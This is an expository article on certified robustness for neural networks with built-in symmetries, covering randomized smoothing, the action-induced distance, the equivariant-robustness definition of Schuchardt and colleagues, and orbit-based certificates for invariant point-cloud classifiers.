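# Certified robustness for group-invariant and group-equivariant neural networks

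## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what is a symmetry?

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove, not just test, that a model's predictions are stable. It grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from ordinary ones by less than a person would notice but get a different and usually wrong answer from a neural network. A robustness certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Researchers developed most certificates for image classifiers, but many other kinds of data have symmetries. A molecule stays the same molecule when rotated, and a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) stays the same graph when its nodes are renumbered. Networks for such data often have the symmetry built in, which requires reconsidering what counts as a small change to the input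 and what counts as an unchanged prediction.

The usual definition of robustness takes two distances and two numbers. Let f be the model and x a clean input. The distance d_in measures how far apart two inputs are, and d_out does the same for two outputs. The input budget ε is the largest perturbation under consideration, and the output tolerance δ is the largest acceptable change of the prediction. In the form that Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give it, the prediction f(x) is robust if

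d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε.

For a classifier, d_out is 0 when two labels agree and 1 when they differ, and δ is 0, so the label may not change. This requirement is too strict for a network that predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule. For such a network, d_out can be the length of the difference between the two force vectors predicted for each atom, averaged over the atoms, and δ can be an error the user can tolerate. For images, d_in is usually the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values.

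An attack searches for an x′ that breaks the condition. A failed search doesn't prove that no such x′ exists, and many defences that resisted the attacks of their day fell to stronger ones later. A certificate covers every x′ within the budget, including those nobody has thought to try. According to *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), the share of test inputs that survive an attack overestimates a model's robustness, while the share with a certificate underestimates it.

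The underestimate arises because most certification methods are sound but not complete, which means that every prediction they certify is robust, but they may not certify every robust prediction. When an incomplete method does not certify a prediction, the prediction may be fragile, or it may be robust and the method too crude to prove it. Complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them.

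Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic (or exact) certificate is mathematically guaranteed to hold. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. If a two-class model decides by the sign of f(x), its label cannot flip within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. A probabilistic certificate comes from a procedure that draws random samples and has some small chance α of certifying a prediction that is not robust. Here α is the probability of drawing misleading samples, not the fraction of perturbations that can change the prediction. If the samples are not misleading, the certificate covers every perturbation in the certified set.

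Exact certificates still give lower certified accuracy than probabilistic ones. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and with a certificate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz-bounded network to two billion parameters and reached 22.4% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Seven years earlier, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported 37% at the same radius, using probabilistic certificates and a far smaller network, on a sample of 500 test images.

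### Gaussian randomized smoothing

The method of Cohen and colleagues builds a smoothed model f from any classifier h, called the base model. For an input x, f returns the class that h predicts most often when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of x. We write p for the probability that h predicts this class on a noisy copy of x.

Now shift the input by some vector of length r. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and for small r the old and new clouds largely overlap. The proof uses nothing about h except that it returned the top class on a share p of the old cloud, and asks which classifier with that property would do worst on the new one. By an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, the worst case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. On the new cloud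 it returns the old class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. This stays above one half, and the class therefore stays on top, as long as r is smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(p). That product is the certified radius.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. After a shift of 0.3, the worst-case classifier still returns the original class with probability 0.75, which falls to 0.5 at a shift of 0.64. At the same noise level, p = 0.6 gives a radius of 0.13 and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

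Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often h returns it. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound on p that fails with probability at most α = 0.001, and put the bound into the formula. In the example above, 0.9 must be this bound, not the observed share. If the bound is at most one half, the procedure abstains. Very large radii are impractical to certify. Even when every sample agrees, a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 samples.

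A variant of the formula also uses the probability q of the runner-up class, and gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) points out that this variant can certify a prediction whose top class has less than half the votes, which the simpler formula cannot. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is about 0.18. However, the variant requires valid bounds for several classes at once. The standard correction splits α among all the classes, which makes each bound looser on ImageNet, with its thousand classes.

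In the two-class form, the certificate is tight, meaning that for any shift longer than the radius, some base model with the same probabilities has a smoothed label that flips. Certifying a larger region therefore requires more information about h, such as a known symmetry. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model f, and the base model h may be as fragile as before. The noise also lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

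Smoothing is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) take about 2,000 model runs per input as typical. They cut the certification step to a single run by calibrating a fast yes-or-no test on a held-out sample, without training a new model. At radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70% of ImageNet predictions and their test approved 56%. Their guarantee is also of a weaker kind. An ordinary certificate is pointwise, meaning that it holds for the specific input, whereas theirs is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future inputs. In at most 5% of those inputs does the test approve a prediction that a perturbation has flipped, but this bound may not hold within a particular class of inputs, and it guarantees nothing about any single input.

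### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, but it does not show whether the label is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on certified robustness and model security, gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one class with probability 0.75 everywhere. All its predictions are certified, and most are wrong. An adversarial example can also lie far enough inside the wrong class's region to be certified, so a certificate does not show that an input is clean.

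This complaint is partly about wording, since the definition does not require correct predictions. Certified accuracy, the figure that papers usually report, would show the constant classifier's errors, but computing it requires known labels, which a deployed system does not have. Zargarbashi and colleagues spell out what can still be guaranteed in deployment. If the received input has a certificate at radius r, and an attacker moved the clean input by at most r, then the clean input would have had the same label. No computation on the network can check the assumption that attackers stay within that limit.

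They may also measure the size of a change differently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 1/388 of its range, less than one grey level out of 255, produces an ℓ2 distance of 1. Rotations and translations are worse, since turning an image by a few degrees can produce an enormous ℓ2 distance. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions. That is plausible, though they base it on how the field presents itself, not on any measurement of what users do.

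A proof of robustness may also fail to hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Proofs usually assume exact real numbers, while computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such details of the deployment environment, and misled every verifier they tested. Because these networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result is more worrying for someone who downloads a model from a stranger than for someone who trained it. Rounding can also make the certifier itself wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with tiny weights for which an earlier certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of zero. That would mean no perturbation could change the network's output, but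 its label flips when the input crosses zero.

### Groups, actions and orbits

The first example is a point cloud of three points in the plane, (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), written as the rows of a matrix. The second is a graph of four nodes in a line, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.

A group is a set of elements with an associative rule for combining any two of them, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element. The rotations of the plane about a fixed point form a group, and so do the 24 ways of renumbering four nodes. A group action is the way a group's elements transform the members of another set, where transforming by h and then by g has the same effect as transforming by the combined element gh. A quarter turn about the origin takes the point cloud to (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0). The renumbering that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2 turns the graph's edges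 into 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4.

The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into. Under rotation, the orbit of the point cloud contains the same triangle at every angle. The orbit of the graph has 12 members rather than 24, because numbering the line from the other end gives the same edges.

A function is invariant if its output does not change when the group acts on its input. The perimeter of the triangle is 12 at every angle, and the graph has three edges under any numbering. A function is equivariant if its output transforms along with its input, f(gx) = g f(x). A quarter turn of the three points also turns their average, from (1, 4/3) to (−4/3, 1). Renumbering the graph's nodes reorders the list of edges per node from 1, 2, 2, 1 to 2, 1, 1, 2. The group may act differently on inputs and outputs. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group leaves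 every output unchanged, as rotations do with class labels.

An action is isometric if it leaves the chosen distance between any two inputs unchanged. Moving the second point of the cloud from (3, 0) to (3.1, 0) produces a new cloud at distance 0.1 from the original. Rotating both clouds by the same angle keeps them 0.1 apart, but doubling the size of both makes the distance 0.2, so scaling is not isometric. An isometric action can still move an input far from where it started. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) applies the Gaussian radius to point clouds by treating the matrix of coordinates as one long vector. With the radius of 0.64 from above, a certificate would cover moving each of the three points by 0.36 in any direction. It would not cover the quarter turn, which moves the cloud a distance of 7.07.

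### Two problems that symmetry raises

A symmetry can belong to the task, which is the unknown true function from inputs to correct answers, or to the model, which is the trained network that approximates that function. Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness by the symmetry of the task and leave open whether the model shares it. A model may lack a symmetry that the task has, as many vision transformers do, or lose one it was designed to have when software interpolates the pixels of a rotated image. It may also have a symmetry that the task lacks. Ignoring rotation is sensible for outlining cell nuclei, but a model that ignores it when reading handwritten digits can't tell a 6 from a 9.

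When a task is symmetric, the first problem is that the usual input distance can be large between equivalent inputs. Graph certificates have traditionally counted changed edges. Schuchardt and colleagues show two isomorphic graphs, meaning graphs that differ only in how their nodes are numbered, that are four deletions and four insertions apart. In the more extreme case of the line of four nodes, the renumbered version shares no edge with the original, so all six possible connections have changed even though the graph is the same. Deleting edge 3–4 counts as only one change, yet it cuts a node off from the rest. Raising the budget to six to cover the renumbering would also admit every other graph on four nodes, including the one with no edges.

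Output distance is not a suitable measure of robustness when the permitted perturbations include transformed copies of the input. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a trajectory from drone footage. If the drone rotates, the image rotates, and the predicted path should rotate too, with or without camera noise. The classic definition would favor a network whose predicted path did not rotate. In the point cloud, the quarter turn moves the correct average by 2.36, so for any smaller tolerance δ, the classic definition applied to rotated inputs would classify even the true function as not robust.

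## What does robustness mean when the task has symmetries?

A definition of robustness for symmetric tasks has to accept the changes in a prediction that the symmetry accounts for and reject the rest. Comparing predictions with correct answers would do this, but the correct answer is unknown for most inputs. Symmetry still provides part of it. For example, a chemist may not know the forces on a molecule's atoms but does know that they rotate with the molecule. Schuchardt and colleagues base their definition only on this partial knowledge, replacing the input distance and then changing how outputs are compared.

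### An input distance that ignores the symmetry

Let d_in be an ordinary distance between inputs, such as the ℓ2 distance, and let G be the group of the task's symmetries, which preserve d_in. The distance d̂ that replaces d_in must meet three requirements.

The new distance d̂ must be invariant, d̂(x, gx′) = d̂(x, x′) for every g in G, so that all transformed copies of a perturbed input lie equally far from the clean one. Otherwise an attacker could take an input out of the certified region just by rotating it. The new distance must also not exceed the old one, d̂(x, x′) ≤ d_in(x, x′), because a model should still withstand sensor noise and measurement errors, which have nothing to do with symmetry. Finally, d̂ must be the largest function that meets these two conditions, since a function that is zero everywhere also meets them.

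Exactly one function qualifies:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g in G of d_in(x, gx′).

This is the action-induced distance, the old distance measured after aligning the perturbed input with the clean one as closely as possible.

To prove it, take any function γ that is invariant and stays below d_in. For every g,

γ(x, x′) = γ(x, gx′) ≤ d_in(x, gx′).

The equality follows from invariance, and the inequality is the bound applied to x and gx′. Since this holds for every g, it holds for the g that minimizes the right-hand side, so every qualifying function γ satisfies γ(x, x′) ≤ d̂(x, x′). It remains to check that d̂ itself qualifies, which the published proof omits. Replacing x′ with hx′ changes the minimum of d_in(x, gx′) over g into the minimum of d_in(x, ghx′) over g. The two are equal because gh runs through the whole group as g does. The minimum is also at most d_in(x, x′), because g can be the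 identity. Hence d̂ is the unique largest qualifying function.

For example, the two-point clouds {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} and {(0, 1.1), (0, −1)} are at ℓ2 distance √(1² + 1.1² + 1² + 1²) = 2.05. Rotating the second cloud about the origin can increase the distance to 2.9, when the clouds point in opposite directions, or reduce it to 0.1, when the second cloud lies at (1.1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the group also contains translations, shifting the rotated cloud by 0.05 moves its points to (1.05, 0) and (−1.05, 0) and reduces the distance to 0.07. No rigid motion can reduce it to zero, because the points are 2 apart in one cloud and 2.1 apart in the other. A perturbation budget of 0.2 around the first cloud therefore excludes the second if distance is measured directly, but includes it if the clouds are aligned first.

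Enlarging the group can reduce the distance but never increase it, so the group should exclude transformations that change an input's meaning, such as a rotation that turns a 6 into a 9.

Requiring d̂ to be the largest such function determines how many inputs the model must withstand. Half the action-induced distance is also invariant and never exceeds d_in, but using it would double the effective budget while leaving the stated ε unchanged. With d̂, the inputs within budget ε are exactly the points gx′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε, which are the old region and all transformed copies of its points. This is because if some g brings a perturbed input to within ε of x, then g⁻¹ takes a point of the old region to that input.

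Schuchardt and colleagues do not claim to have invented this distance. For point clouds it is the registration distance, and for graphs a form of graph edit distance. Topologists call it the natural pseudo-distance, as in *Towards a topological-geometrical theory of group equivariant non-expansive operators for data analysis* (2018) and the recent introduction *Persistent Homology and Equivariance in Data Analysis* (2026). It appears in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) as the quotient metric, a distance between whole orbits. Schuchardt and colleagues' new contribution in 2023 was to argue that a definition of robustness should use it. Some earlier papers on point clouds had already used distances that ignore the order of the points, such as the Hausdorff distance. Minimising over the group leaves such a distance unchanged, so their results fit the new definition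 as they stand.

The "pseudo" is there because two different inputs in the same orbit have distance zero. Otherwise d̂ behaves as a distance should, provided the action is isometric. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, prove the triangle inequality in a few lines. If g brings x to within a of y, and h brings y to within b of z, then hg brings x to within a + b of z, since applying h to both gx and y keeps them a apart. Isometry also makes it pointless to transform both inputs. *Banach-like metrics and metrics of compact sets* (2007) shows that minimising over two group elements then gives the same value as minimising over one. (Actions that are not isometric raise a separate question, about which predictions a certificate should cover.)

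For some groups, no best alignment exists. Suppose G contains only the rotations of the plane by a rational number of degrees. If a point is turned by √2 degrees, rotations in G can bring it arbitrarily close to its original position but never exactly back. The minimum must then be replaced by an infimum (the greatest lower bound), and Schuchardt and colleagues add the missing limit points to the set of perturbed inputs. This rarely matters in practice. *Bi-Lipschitz Quotient embedding for Euclidean Group actions on Data* (2024) proves that the minimum exists for every closed group of rigid motions, including the group of all rotations and translations.

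### Comparing outputs after undoing the transformation

The new input distance makes the output problem worse, because a rotated input is now at distance zero from the original. Suppose the task is to predict the arrow from the second point of a cloud to the first. For the cloud {(1, 0), (−1, 0)}, the correct arrow is (2, 0), and after a counterclockwise quarter turn it is (0, 2).

The remedy is to undo the group element on the output before comparing, so if g acted on the input, we compare f(x) with g⁻¹f(gx). A model that returns (0, 2) for the turned cloud has an error of zero, since turning that arrow back gives (2, 0). A model that returns (2, 0) at every orientation has an error of 2.83, since turning its answer back gives (0, −2).

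The output comparison should undo the particular g that acted on the input. Minimising over the group, as for inputs, would ignore any rotation of the whole output, including one that makes it wrong. Every arrow of length 2 is a rotation of every other, so the model that always returns (2, 0) would have zero error, and so would a model whose arrow points in a direction unrelated to the cloud. A force predictor could get the length of every force and the angles between them right, rotate the whole set by an arbitrary angle, and still have zero error. In a simulation, the atoms would then move the wrong way.

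Aligning outputs before comparing them makes sense when the input has no orientation. A protein-folding network receives a sequence of amino acids and predicts a shape in space, and the orientation of that shape carries no information. *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (2021) therefore aligns the structures predicted before and after a small change to the sequence, then measures how much they still differ. The remaining root-mean-square deviation was 0.119 ångström for one protein and 25.641 for another. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) applies the same measure to 111 COVID-19 proteins. In both studies the attacker changes the sequence and cannot rotate the input, so there is no particular rotation to undo.

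### The definition

Together, the two changes give the definition of Schuchardt and colleagues. For a task whose true function is equivariant under G, a prediction f(x) is equivariant-robust with budget ε and tolerance δ if

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′)) ≤ δ for every g in G and every x′ with d_in(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Suppose we perturb the clean input by at most ε in the original distance, then transform the result by any element of the group. We run the model on this input, undo the transformation on the output, and compare it with the clean prediction. The model is robust if the difference is at most δ for every such perturbation and group element. The bound ε does not limit the transformation.

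For the true function, g⁻¹ cancels g, leaving only its response to the small perturbation. The definition removes only the false alarms that come from symmetry, so the true function can still fail it if the correct answer changes quickly near x, as forces do when two atoms almost touch.

Equivariant robustness is also stricter than classic robustness for models that lack the symmetry. For example, a model that predicts the arrow but stretches its horizontal part by a tenth returns (2.2, 0) for the cloud {(1, 0), (−1, 0)}. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who cannot rotate the cloud can change the output by at most 0.16, by moving the two points 0.07 each in opposite directions. The prediction is therefore robust in the classic sense at a tolerance of 0.2. An attacker who can also rotate the cloud could move the points 0.07 each towards each other, which shrinks the correct arrow to length 1.86,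 and then turn the cloud by 90 degrees. The model does not stretch the arrow when it is vertical, so turning the output back gives (1.86, 0). This differs from the clean prediction by 0.34, which exceeds the tolerance, so the prediction is not equivariant-robust.

If the task has no symmetry, G contains only the identity, and the definition reduces to the classic one. If ε is zero, the input changes only through the transformations in G, and δ bounds the equivariance error at x. For the stretching model, that error is 0.2.

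Chemists already check the ε = 0 case for interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes a check that rotates a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways. A model passes if the average difference is below 0.005 eV for energy and below 0.005 eV/Å for forces, after accounting for the rotation. Despite the title, this is a test rather than a certificate in the terms used here, because an average over eight rotations of one cluster can miss a bad rotation or a bad structure. This is a real risk for models without built-in symmetry. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark of interatomic potentials, measured the rotation error of forces at ten random axes and five angles. For two versions of the non-equivariant model ORB, the error grew as the simulated structures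 became more unusual.

A proof has to cover a whole region of inputs. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a procedure for networks made of piecewise-linear units. For a given transformation, the procedure checks whether the output on the transformed input equals the transformed output, exactly or within a tolerance, everywhere in a chosen domain.

Robustness to particular transformations, such as rotations of an image, also fits this framework. When the transformations form a group and the label should not change, robustness to them is the ε = 0 case of an invariant task. Rotations of up to ten degrees do not form a group, since two of them can add up to twenty, and robustness to them alone is a weaker property. Interpolation can also prevent rotations of a pixel image from being a true group action. In either case, one can define d_in so that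 the inputs within budget are exactly the rotated images, which gives an instance of the classic definition.

The framework does not cover some symmetries. Schuchardt and colleagues mention the symmetries of quantum wave functions and also local gauge symmetry, in which the transformation may differ from place to place.

### Models that share the task's symmetry

Checking every perturbation together with every group element looks much harder than checking the perturbations alone. For a model with the task's own equivariance it is no harder at all. If f(gx) = g f(x) for all inputs and all g, then

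g⁻¹f(gx′) = g⁻¹g f(x′) = f(x′).

The condition no longer contains the group element. It is now d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ within ε of x, which is the classic definition of robustness. So an equivariant model's prediction is equivariant-robust if and only if it is robust in the classic sense, with the same ε and δ.

A certificate computed for such a model without considering symmetry therefore covers more inputs than its radius suggests. For the model that predicts the arrow exactly, with ε = 0.1, the output for {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} can change by at most 0.14. By the theorem, this bound also covers {(0, 1.1), (0, −1)}, which is at an ℓ2 distance of 2.05. The model predicts (0, 2.1) there, and turning that back gives (2.1, 0), which is 0.1 from the clean prediction.

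Schuchardt and colleagues apply the same interpretation to a published result from 3DVerifier, a certification method for PointNet, a point-cloud classifier whose output does not depend on the order of the points. On average, 3DVerifier can certify ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.959. Since reordering the points changes neither the correct label nor PointNet's prediction, each certificate also holds at the same radius when distance is measured after the best matching of the points, with no further computation. Schuchardt and Günnemann had proved in 2022 that an invariant point-cloud classifier is constant on such enlarged regions, and the later definition gives a reason to want this property.

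The theorem also avoids a computation that may be impossible in practice. Deciding whether two graphs are within a given edit distance of each other is NP-hard, so measuring distances is not a practical way to work through the new set of perturbed inputs. Replacing the exact matching of nodes with a soft one, in which a node may correspond partly to several others, makes the problem tractable but admits additional inputs, so the resulting guarantee is pessimistic. With an equivariant model, the certifier uses only the old distance and never looks for the best alignment. A user who wants to know whether one particular graph lies in the certified region of another must still solve the hard problem. For rotations alone, that question is easy because finding the best rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a known solution.

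One half of the theorem holds for any model, equivariant or not. Choosing the identity for g shows that every equivariant-robust prediction is also robust in the classic sense. A successful classic attack therefore disproves both kinds of robustness, but a classic certificate proves equivariant robustness only if the model is exactly equivariant.

### When only some outputs matter

Many tasks require one prediction per node, atom or pixel, and a user may care about only a few of these predictions. The definition extends to this case, provided that one applies the inverse of the group element to the complete output before selecting the entries of interest.

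In the line of four nodes, the edge counts are 1, 2, 2, 1, and after the renumbering used earlier they are 2, 1, 1, 2. Suppose only node 1, with its edge count of 1, matters. Picking the first entry of the new list gives 2, which is the count for the old node 2, and reordering can't correct this once only one number is left. Undoing the renumbering before picking an entry restores the list 1, 2, 2, 1, whose first entry is the correct count of 1.

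Schuchardt and colleagues give a geometric version of the same mistake. Rotating a point cloud about its centre and then selecting some points is different from selecting those points first and rotating them about their own centre. Suppose a model correctly returns the positions it is given, and the input is the triangle (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4). A half turn about the triangle's centre moves the first point to (2, 8/3). If we select that point and then try to undo the turn by rotating it about its own centre, it stays at (2, 8/3). We then measure an error of 3.33, the distance to its original position, even though the model made no error.

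In addition to the total budget ε, one can limit the perturbation of each node or atom n to at most ρₙ. These limits apply before the group acts, so that each limit stays with its own node when the numbering changes. If the model is equivariant, the group action can again be ignored, and an existing certificate that covers a subset of the outputs under local limits applies without changes.

### Competing definitions

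Later work has not settled on this definition. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studies whether symmetric layers protect image classifiers, and keeps the classic requirement that the output stay constant within an ℓp distance. By the theorem above, this loses nothing for a fully invariant classifier. However, the paper's networks combine ordinary convolutional features with rotation- and scale-equivariant ones. Such a network may not be invariant as a whole, in which case a bound at one orientation does not carry over to the others.

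*SeFaR* (2026) studies semantic-feature robustness, which requires the output to stay the same when a meaningful feature of the input changes, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. This is reasonable for labels, but a force predictor whose output stayed the same when the input's orientation changed would be wrong. *SeFaR* itself tests the more flexible condition that outputs still meet a stated requirement after such changes.

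The output distance can also be unsuitable when the model is equivariant. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies a rotation-equivariant network that predicts the angle by which a digit has been turned. The certificate treats the angle as an ordinary number between −180 and 180 degrees, so predictions of 179 and −179 degrees count as 358 degrees apart, although they differ by 2. Since rotating the input can move a correct prediction across the ±180-degree boundary, equivariant-robustness would require a distance measured around the circle.

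Research on the stability of graph networks uses another family of definitions, which minimise over the group on the output side too. To compare a network on two graphs, *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) applies the same permutation to the input and the output, takes the largest difference over all node signals of length 1, and chooses the permutation that makes this difference smallest. *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same distance, and *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) also measures perturbations at the best permutation. For an equivariant network, this amounts to aligning the graphs and comparing outputs in the ordinary way, which agrees with undoing the group element. For any other network, it depends on the most favourable node numbering, whereas equivariant-robustness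 depends on the worst.

Levin and colleagues bound the distance between the orbits of two outputs by a constant times the distance between the orbits of the inputs, minimising separately on each side. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) obtains similar bounds by taking the infimum over relabellings. Levin and colleagues consider only equivariant models, which rules out arbitrary rotations of the answer, and they prove that the ordinary Lipschitz condition implies theirs. The converse fails. For example, a model that leaves every point of the plane within distance 1 of the origin unchanged and rotates every point farther out by 90 degrees about the origin is exactly equivariant under rotation. Moving an input from (0.99, 0) to (1.01, 0) moves the output from (0.99, 0) to (0, 1.01), a change of 1.41, but the distance between the two output orbits is only 0.02.

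Levin and colleagues aim instead to compare a network's behaviour on inputs of different sizes, such as two graphs sampled separately from one source. The nodes of two such graphs have no common numbering, so there is no known group element to undo. An attacker's perturbation starts from a definite clean input. The definition of Schuchardt and colleagues suits this case better because it would register the jump of 1.41.

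## How much more can be certified once a model is known to be invariant?

Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the Gaussian certificate depends on the base model only through p, the probability of the top class under noise, so any two models with the same p get the same worst-case bound. Even for a rotation-invariant model, the bound also covers classifiers whose answer changes when the input is rotated.

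Schuchardt and Günnemann asked how much more a proof can certify if it uses the model's invariance. They call the resulting certificates gray-box, because they combine a black-box method, which uses only a model's outputs, with one fact about how the model works inside. Their orbit-based certificate enlarges a region that another method has already certified. Their tight certificate is the strongest that p and the invariance permit, but it is much harder to compute and added almost nothing on realistic data.

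### Enlarging a certified region by its orbits

Suppose f is invariant under a group G, and we have proved that f returns the label y everywhere in a region B around the clean input X. The orbit-based certificate then covers every transformed copy of every point in B.

The certificate extends to the enlarged region because any input X′ in that region has the form gZ, for some Z in B and g in G. Invariance gives f(gZ) = f(Z), and the original certificate gives f(Z) = y, so f(X′) = y.

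This argument does not depend on smoothing, so B can come from any certification method. In 2022, however, smoothing was the only choice for rotation-invariant networks, because no method analysed their weights directly. When smoothing is used, the smoothed model must be invariant, not just the base model. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate preserves invariance to rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings of the points, because transforming the input transforms the distribution of noisy copies in the same way.

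When B is a ball of radius r, the enlarged region consists of all inputs whose action-induced distance from X is less than r. The test for whether a given X′ is in this region depends on the group.

For translations, the perturbation Δ = X′ − X is a list of displacements, one per point. Translating X′ adds the same vector to every displacement, and the sum of squares is smallest when that vector cancels the average displacement. The test is therefore whether Δ has length less than r after the mean displacement is subtracted from each entry.

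In the earlier example, the triangle (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) has a certified radius of 0.64. Moving its three points to the right by 1, 1 and 1.3 is a perturbation of length 1.92, far outside the ball. Translation invariance lets us subtract the mean displacement of 1.1, which leaves −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, with length 0.24, so the certificate covers the perturbation. Invariance also helps when only one point moves. Displacing one corner by 0.7 exceeds the radius, but subtracting the mean reduces the length to 0.57. This benefit shrinks as clouds grow, because when one of N points moves, subtracting the mean multiplies the length by √(1 − 1/N), which is 0.9995 for 1,024 points.

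For rotations, the task is to find the rotation R that brings X′ closest to X. Store each cloud as a matrix with one point per row, and form the small square matrix M = X′ᵀX. Its singular value decomposition M = U S Vᵀ writes M as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes by the singular values in S, and another rotation or reflection. The best R is V Uᵀ, unless that matrix is a reflection, in which case one flips the sign belonging to the smallest singular value. The squared distance after alignment is

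‖X‖² + ‖X′‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values),

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinates, and the smallest singular value counts as negative if a flip was necessary.

Suppose someone moves the triangle's corner from (3, 0) to (3.1, 0) and then gives the whole cloud a quarter turn, producing (0, 0), (0, 3.1), (−4, 0). The matrix M has rows (0, −16) and (9.3, 0) and singular values 16 and 9.3. The squared distance is 25 + 25.61 − 2 × 25.3 = 0.01, so the distance is 0.1, which is how far the corner moved before the turn.

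If the model ignores both rotations and translations, the user centres both clouds and then finds the best rotation. If it also ignores reflections, the sign flip is unnecessary. For reorderings of the points, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching in polynomial time. Combining reorderings with rotations and translations gives point cloud registration, which has no efficient exact solution. An approximate answer is still safe, because any alignment that brings X′ within r of X proves that the certificate covers X′. At worst, a poor alignment makes the user reject an input that the certificate covers.

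### Finding the worst invariant classifier

The orbit-based certificate applies invariance after the main proof. A stronger proof might apply it earlier, in the search for the worst-case classifier. Schuchardt and Günnemann consider only invariant classifiers that return y with probability at least p on noisy copies of X, and find the lowest probability with which such a classifier can return y on noisy copies of X′. If this minimum is above one half, the prediction at X′ is certain to be y. No certificate that uses only p and the invariance can be stronger.

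An invariant classifier must give the same label to all members of each orbit, which imposes infinitely many conditions. The proof removes these conditions by choosing one representative per orbit. For translations, the representative is the point cloud shifted so that its first point lies at the origin. For rotations of the plane, it is the cloud rotated so that its first point lies on the positive x-axis. In three dimensions, the cloud is also rotated around that axis until its second point lies in the upper half of the xy-plane. A tiny change in the input can change the representative abruptly, but this doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on how likely each representative is.

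The labels of the representatives completely determine an invariant classifier, and any choice of labels gives one, so the problem no longer needs an invariance constraint. The noise around the clean input X gives one probability distribution over representatives, and the noise around the perturbed input X′ gives another. We want the set of representatives that has probability p under the first distribution and the smallest possible probability under the second.

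The Neyman–Pearson lemma solves this problem. The worst classifier returns y wherever the perturbed density divided by the clean density is at most some threshold κ. Intuitively, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains, this classifier returns y on samples that are likely around the clean input but unlikely around the perturbed one.

The density of a representative collects the density of its whole orbit, so computing it means integrating over the group. For rotations, the noise around X has a density at RZ proportional to exp(−‖RZ − X‖²/2σ²). Expanding the square gives ‖RZ‖², ‖X‖² and a product term. Rotation does not change the length of Z, so the part with ‖RZ‖² cancels when we divide the two densities, and the part with ‖X‖² is a constant that we can absorb into κ. This leaves

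β_X(Z) = ∫ exp(⟨RZ, X⟩/σ²) dR,

where ⟨RZ, X⟩ multiplies matching coordinates of the two clouds and adds up the results, and the integral gives all rotations equal weight. The exponential is a kernel, a measure of how similar two clouds are, and β_X averages it over every orientation of Z. The worst invariant classifier returns y when β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) ≤ κ. Researchers had long used group averages to build invariant models. Here the average follows from the invariance condition alone.

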